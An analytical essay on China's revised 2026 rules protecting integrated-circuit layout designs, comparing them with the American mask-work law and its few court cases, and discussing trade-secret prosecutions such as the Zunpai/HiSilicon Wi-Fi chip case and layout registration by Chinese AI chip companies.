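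Kasch also expected design software to help copiers by taking over work that once required skilled engineers. It does, and it has also made the layout right less useful. A copier that has extracted the list of logic gates from a digital chip can have software place and connect them again, using the foundry's own standard cells. The new layout may take days or weeks instead of months and will normally differ from the original throughout, so the copier has little reason to trace the original and risk a lawsuit.

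Analog layout is harder to automate than digital layout, since small differences in position can disturb a sensitive signal. So the layout right should be most useful for analog and mixed analog-digital chips made on older processes. The few well-known Chinese cases fit this pattern. They concern an electricity-meter chip, a battery-protection chip and a display driver, none of which needs a leading-edge factory.

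### Four decades of the American law

The United States has had such a right the longest, since the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. The act protects a "mask work", a series of related images that represent a chip's three-dimensional pattern. Like the Chinese decree, it leaves ideas and methods to patent law.

The industry had described copying as an urgent threat. According to 1983 figures cited by Kasch, an advanced chip cost $40 million to $50 million to develop, while copying one took three to six months and cost $50,000 to $100,000. Yet few companies used the right once they had it. JD Supra's *Understanding Mask Work*, a lawyers' guide, counts 646 registrations from 2010 to 2022, or about 50 a year. CNIPA takes a little over three weeks to register 646 layouts.

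TMCA's *How Technology Made a Copyright Law Obsolete* gives a higher American figure of slightly more than 1,000 registrations from 2008 to 2012. Both numbers can be right only if more than 350 of those registrations date from 2008 and 2009. Either figure is tiny for an industry that releases thousands of new chips a year.

Only two disputes led to important appeal decisions. In *Brooktree v. AMD*, Brooktree accused Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) of copying a memory cell from its chips, which turned digital image data into analog signals for high-resolution screens. The ten-transistor cell was repeated more than 6,000 times and took up about 80% of the chip's area.

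AMD answered with records of its own design work. It had spent more than 15 months on its chips and at least as much money as Brooktree. In 1988 the court declined to stop AMD's sales before the trial, partly because of these records. Brooktree argued that the records showed only a series of incompetent attempts, and the jury later awarded Brooktree $26 million for infringement of its layouts and several patents.

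The appeal court upheld the verdict in 1992. AMD had argued that it could not have infringed because at least 20% of its chip was not copied. The court disagreed, holding that copying the layout of a core cell could be enough. It treated AMD's design records as evidence of independent effort, but not as conclusive proof that the layout was original. China's rules on copied parts and original layouts are similar, so even detailed design records might not protect a Chinese company.

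The other case, *Altera v. Clear Logic*, is more relevant to AI chips. Altera sold programmable chips that customers configured with its software, and Clear Logic offered to turn a customer's finished configuration into a cheaper chip with fixed functions. The main dispute over the layout right was whether Altera's grouping of circuits was a physical part of the layout or only an idea, according to Hsieh's *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law* (2018). In 2005 an appeals court ruled that the placement of the groups was part of the protected layout and upheld a verdict for Altera.

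By that reasoning, the owner of the 64-block accelerator might have a claim against a competitor that copied the physical positions of its blocks, memories and connections, even if the transistors inside the blocks were different. A Chinese court could reach a similar result, because Article 6 protects original combinations of conventional parts. But the owner would have to show that its floor plan was unusual. A plain grid of eight rows and eight columns would probably be conventional, and a competitor would still be free to copy only the number of blocks.

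### Why was the American law so rarely used?

Kasch's main explanation is that the kind of copying Congress had in mind was already disappearing. One of the two published examples before Congress in 1979 was a memory chip that Toshiba had allegedly copied from Intel. Kasch compared photographs of the two chips and found the same overall plan, but Toshiba's chip was smaller, its transistors apparently ran in a different direction, and it seemed to have two metal layers instead of one. It had also come out a year and a half after Intel's. Kasch thought it was probably legitimate reverse engineering. The other example, a Soviet version of an Intel memory chip from 1974, did look like a slavish copy.

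This explanation applies only partly to China. It fits advanced digital chips, but Chinese courts have found copying in simpler ones. Companies that share a foundry also face a lower technical barrier to copying than American copiers did. China's legislators had better evidence than Congress did that some companies copy layouts, although officials published no figures on how many do.

Kasch also thought that companies might have been waiting for a court to clarify the Act, and hoped that the $26 million verdict would end their doubts. But Altera's was the only notable case in the next 13 years, apart from a 1995 claim that Hsieh mentions in a footnote, and Hsieh found no litigation under the Act between 2005 and 2018. Higher damages alone may therefore not lead more companies to enforce the Chinese right. The comparison is imperfect because the jury's award also covered patents, but potential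 plaintiffs could see that a large award was possible, and still few sued.

The registration figures make it hard to believe that there were few lawsuits only because the Act deterred copying. An American layout loses its protection if its owner doesn't register it within two years, and most went unregistered, so copiers of most American chips would soon have had nothing to fear from the Act. Deterrence is more plausible in China, at least for copiers of Chinese chips. With roughly 10,000 new registrations a year, a copier can't safely assume that its target is unregistered.

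Hsieh reports that many lawyers and academics considered the Act too narrow to be useful outside a few situations. That criticism applies fully to China's decree, which has the same limits. China has far more registrations, but this does not disprove the criticism, because Chinese companies can also use registrations to qualify for tax relief and other benefits. If most companies registered for that reason, China could have a large register and still few lawsuits.

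American lawyers disagree about whether the right is useful. The JD Supra guide recommends registration because it costs only $150 and can support a claim later. It notes that AMD, which lost *Brooktree*, registered 191 layouts between 1990 and 2001. TMCA calls the law obsolete, but it overlooks *Altera* when it describes *Brooktree* as the only federal case to have analysed the statute in detail and found a violation. Both views fit a right that is cheap to obtain and occasionally valuable.

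Chinese law may favour holders more than American law does in cases of reverse engineering. According to the congressional explanation that Kasch discusses, a defendant with good records of reverse engineering infringes only if its chip is "substantially identical" to the original. Without such records, substantial similarity is enough. The Chinese decree has no such stricter test.

### Will the 2026 changes make a difference?

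Li's commentary in China IP News argues that clearer rights, the duty of good faith and punitive damages will together increase the cost of infringement and help to curb it "at the source". The argument is sound for the company that traces the charger controller, because it would face a better-defined claim and higher damages.

A clearer right also helps competitors avoid infringing it. If the charger company's statement of originality becomes public, a competitor can see which areas to redraw and copy the conventional parts without risk. This is fair, because competitors should be free to use what everyone in the industry uses. But clearer rights may then lead to more redesigns rather than more victories in court.

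Easier cancellation should remove some worthless registrations and make the surviving ones more credible, especially those that have withstood a challenge. But it also gives every defendant another way to fight back, and a small holder may not be able to pay for an infringement case and a cancellation case at the same time. The change is more likely to improve the quality of claims than to increase their number.

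Even fivefold damages don't stop lawful copying, including by a competitor with its own layout. They matter only if someone copies a registered arrangement and the holder discovers the copy, can afford to sue and wins.

A capable copier can still draw a new layout, but that takes more time and money than tracing the original. Suppose, using invented figures, that tracing the charger controller would take four months and RMB 500,000, while working out the circuit and drawing a new layout would take a year and RMB 2 million. The right would then give the charger company eight more months without that competitor and make the competitor spend an extra RMB 1.5 million. Eight months is a useful lead for a chip that sells for only three years, but the lead would almost disappear if software could produce the new layout in two weeks.

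The scarcity of known lawsuits is a more serious objection, though it is difficult to measure. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *White Paper on Intellectual Property Prosecution Work (2025)* (2026), from China's highest prosecuting body, offers a small clue. Chinese prosecutors can ask courts to reconsider final civil and administrative judgments. Of the 228 final administrative judgments on intellectual property and related matters that they reviewed in 2025, 181 concerned trademarks, 31 patents and 12 monopolies, so at most four concerned layouts. These figures are weak evidence about infringement lawsuits, which are civil cases, but they give no sign that layout disputes are common.

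A stronger right could also do harm if companies use bad registrations against honest competitors, as has happened recently under Chinese copyright law. China IP Law Update's *China’s SPP Releases 2025 Typical Cases of Criminal Intellectual Property Protection* (2026) describes a seller who traced popular cartoon images, obtained false copyright registrations for them and sold the supposed rights. Four buyers who knew about the fraud sued online shops and collected more than RMB 1 million. Courts sentenced the buyers to prison terms ranging from two years, four months to three years, two months, and the seller to three years, five months.

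Layout registration has the same weakness, because CNIPA does not test originality before registering a layout. The scheme would be harder to repeat with chips, since a plaintiff must open the defendant's product and compare its layers. A chip company also has more reason to fight than a small shop, which will pay a few hundred yuan to end a dispute over a cartoon bear. The case also shows that someone who fabricates a right and sues with it can face far worse than cancellation.

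### Secrets that leave with employees

The most valuable information about an advanced chip is often on a company's computers. Someone who takes the design files gets the circuits, the test results and the reasons for each decision, most of which can't be recovered by examining the chip under a microscope. Trade-secret law is the main protection against taking the files, and unlike the layout right, it has criminal penalties.

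Zunpai, a chip company in Nanjing, is a good example. Huawei began developing Wi-Fi chips in 2011 and later handed the project to its subsidiary HiSilicon. According to AFD China's *Huawei Chip Theft Case Verdict Now Final* (2025), a manager surnamed Zhang, who had led HiSilicon's radio-frequency chip development, left in February 2021 and founded Zunpai the next month. Zhang recruited four senior technical staff from HiSilicon to run Zunpai's technical departments, and together they decided to develop similar Wi-Fi chips.

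They then hired seven more HiSilicon employees, offering high salaries and better careers. Taibo's *The involved valuation exceeds 300 million yuan!* (2025) relays the prosecutors' account of what happened next. At Zunpai's request, these seven obtained technical information before and after they resigned, some with the help of two people who still worked at HiSilicon. They took screenshots, copied material and sent it over WeChat. The aim was to shorten development, reach mass production sooner and attract investors. Zunpai raised several hundred million yuan in 2022 and completed another funding round in 2023.

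Shanghai prosecutors charged all 14 people in April 2024. The prosecutors had to show that more than 40 items of technical information were not publicly known, that Zunpai had the same information, and which defendant was responsible for which item. They hired senior engineers from the communications industry to explain the technology. The information was valued at RMB 317 million in the case.

The Shanghai Third Intermediate People's Court convicted all 14 on 28 July 2025, and nobody appealed:

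| Defendants | Prison sentence | Fine in RMB |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Six years | 3 million |
| Four technical executives | Three to five years | 1.2 million to 1.5 million each |
| Nine others | Suspended sentences | 200,000 to 1 million each |

AFD China adds that the court banned Zhang from the chip industry for five years, and that Zunpai had to destroy the related technology and leave about RMB 95 million in cash frozen. The fines total at most RMB 18 million, less than 6% of the estimated value of the information. But prison and the loss of the company would deter most founders more than any multiple of a licence fee.

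The layout right could hardly have replaced this prosecution. Registering HiSilicon's finished chips would not have covered unpublished circuit designs or test results. HiSilicon would also have had to wait for a product to compare with its own, and Zunpai's engineers could have used what they had learned to draw a different layout. Trade-secret law covers taking the information as well as using it.

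Trade secret law protects only information that is secret, and Chinese courts do not treat reverse engineering a product bought on the open market as theft of a trade secret. A stranger who buys the charger controller and traces its layout therefore does not steal a trade secret, but may infringe the layout right. In the energy-meter case, a designer had moved from one company to the other, so HiTrend might have been able to use both trade secret law and the layout right.

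Prosecutions for infringing trade secrets are still rare. In 2025, prosecutors brought 71 such cases against 156 people, across all industries, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate. Another two cases, against three people, concerned secrets obtained or supplied for foreign organisations. Together, these cases made up 0.8% of the year's 9,135 prosecutions for intellectual property crimes, most of which involved counterfeit trademarks. In one case in Zhejiang, a court imprisoned a former employee of a well-known Chinese semiconductor company for giving its secrets to an organisation abroad.

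A company can also sue for compensation. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026) describes a dispute over stolen technical drawings, which did not involve chips. The criminal court took RMB 700,000 from the seller of the drawings, and the Supreme People's Court later ordered the buyer to pay RMB 10.27 million. The civil award was larger because it covered the buyer's profit from production and included punitive damages. A chip company whose files have turned up at a competitor therefore has reason to sue as well as go to the police.

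Administrative authorities can also handle trade-secret cases. Under the market regulator's new provisions, departments at the level of a larger city or above normally take those about technical secrets. Copying software can also be prosecuted as criminal copyright infringement. In one of the prosecutors' model cases, the copiers had reverse engineered the software of a solar-power inverter. Someone who copies an AI accelerator's drivers or compiler could face a similar charge.

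### What Chinese AI chip designers register

Layout rights do not seem central to the AI chip business, judging by Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip companies. Its 2025 annual report lists six layout registrations at the end of the year, alongside 1,734 granted patents and 65 software copyrights. Cambricon added no layout registrations that year, though it earned almost RMB 6.5 billion, nearly all of it from chips and related products for data centres.

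The report lists 693 Cambricon patents on processor architecture and 233 on instruction sets, neither of which layout rights can cover. Cambricon has patents in six of its seven groups of chip technology. For the seventh, physical design (including layout) on advanced processes such as 7 nanometres, it lists only "non-patented technology", presumably know-how that it keeps secret.

Moore Threads, which designs graphics processors that also run AI models, makes more use of the right. It held 37 layout rights in June 2025, along with 468 invention patents and 33 software copyrights, according to the CITIC Securities letter. The company was only five years old, so it has evidently registered layouts regularly. The letter lists layout registration among the ways the company protects its core technology, but warns investors that competitors could still imitate or steal that technology.

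Huawei is not publicly listed, so it has no prospectus with a comparable count. It is unclear whether Huawei, Cambricon or Moore Threads has ever sued anyone over a copied layout, and none of China's best-known layout judgments involves an AI chip. The figures show that AI chip designers register some layouts, but they are not evidence that registration has protected those designers from copying.

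Cambricon's preference for patents and secrecy makes commercial sense. Few competitors could photograph and trace a 7-nanometre processor, and even fewer could get the copy manufactured. A competitor would gain more from hiring the engineers who designed it, as the founders of Zunpai did with Wi-Fi chips. Registering the layout would mainly help against a supplier that misused the design file.

Memory chips could be an exception. AI accelerators need large amounts of fast memory, and a memory chip repeats a few small circuits an enormous number of times. *Brooktree* shows how much can depend on one such circuit. An original arrangement that made each circuit slightly smaller would be valuable and fairly easy to compare with a competitor's. However, a memory chip's function dictates much of its layout, as Kasch found with Intel's and Toshiba's chips, and many arrangements will be conventional.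 CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, would still be a more promising company to watch for AI-related layout disputes than a processor designer.

### What outside observers expect

Most published comments on the decree are favourable, but several come from people close to the authorities. China Daily's *Revised rules will help boost innovation in IC design* (2026) quotes Huang, Li and Cui, who expect the revision to encourage innovation in photonic, quantum and other new chips. All three wrote for CNIPA, which helped to draft the rules, so their explanations are useful but not an independent assessment of the likely effect.

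The commentary on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog comes from outside that circle and calls the revision "an exemplary update". It presents the decree as the legal half of a policy whose economic half is long-term investment in companies such as CXMT, which had 7.67% of world sales of working memory in the last quarter of 2025. This view is sensible, but CXMT grew under the old layout rules, so its rise can't be evidence for the new ones. The commentary also says the decree allows damages of up to RMB 5 million, which were only in the 2024 draft, so it somewhat overstates the remedies.

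Montufar-Helu's comment to AsiaOne sets a more modest standard because it concerns the quality of registrations rather than the amount of copying. The decree could meet that standard even if lawsuits remained rare. USITO, an industry body, focused on market access and technology transfer, which suggests its American members were more worried about new obligations than hopeful about new rights.

Detailed criticism of the decree is harder to find, and the best evidence for a sceptical view is still the American record. All of these assessments predate 15 October 2026, when the rules took effect, so they are predictions. Judging the rules more reliably would require several years of court decisions and, above all, data on how many rights holders sue and what happens to the copies.
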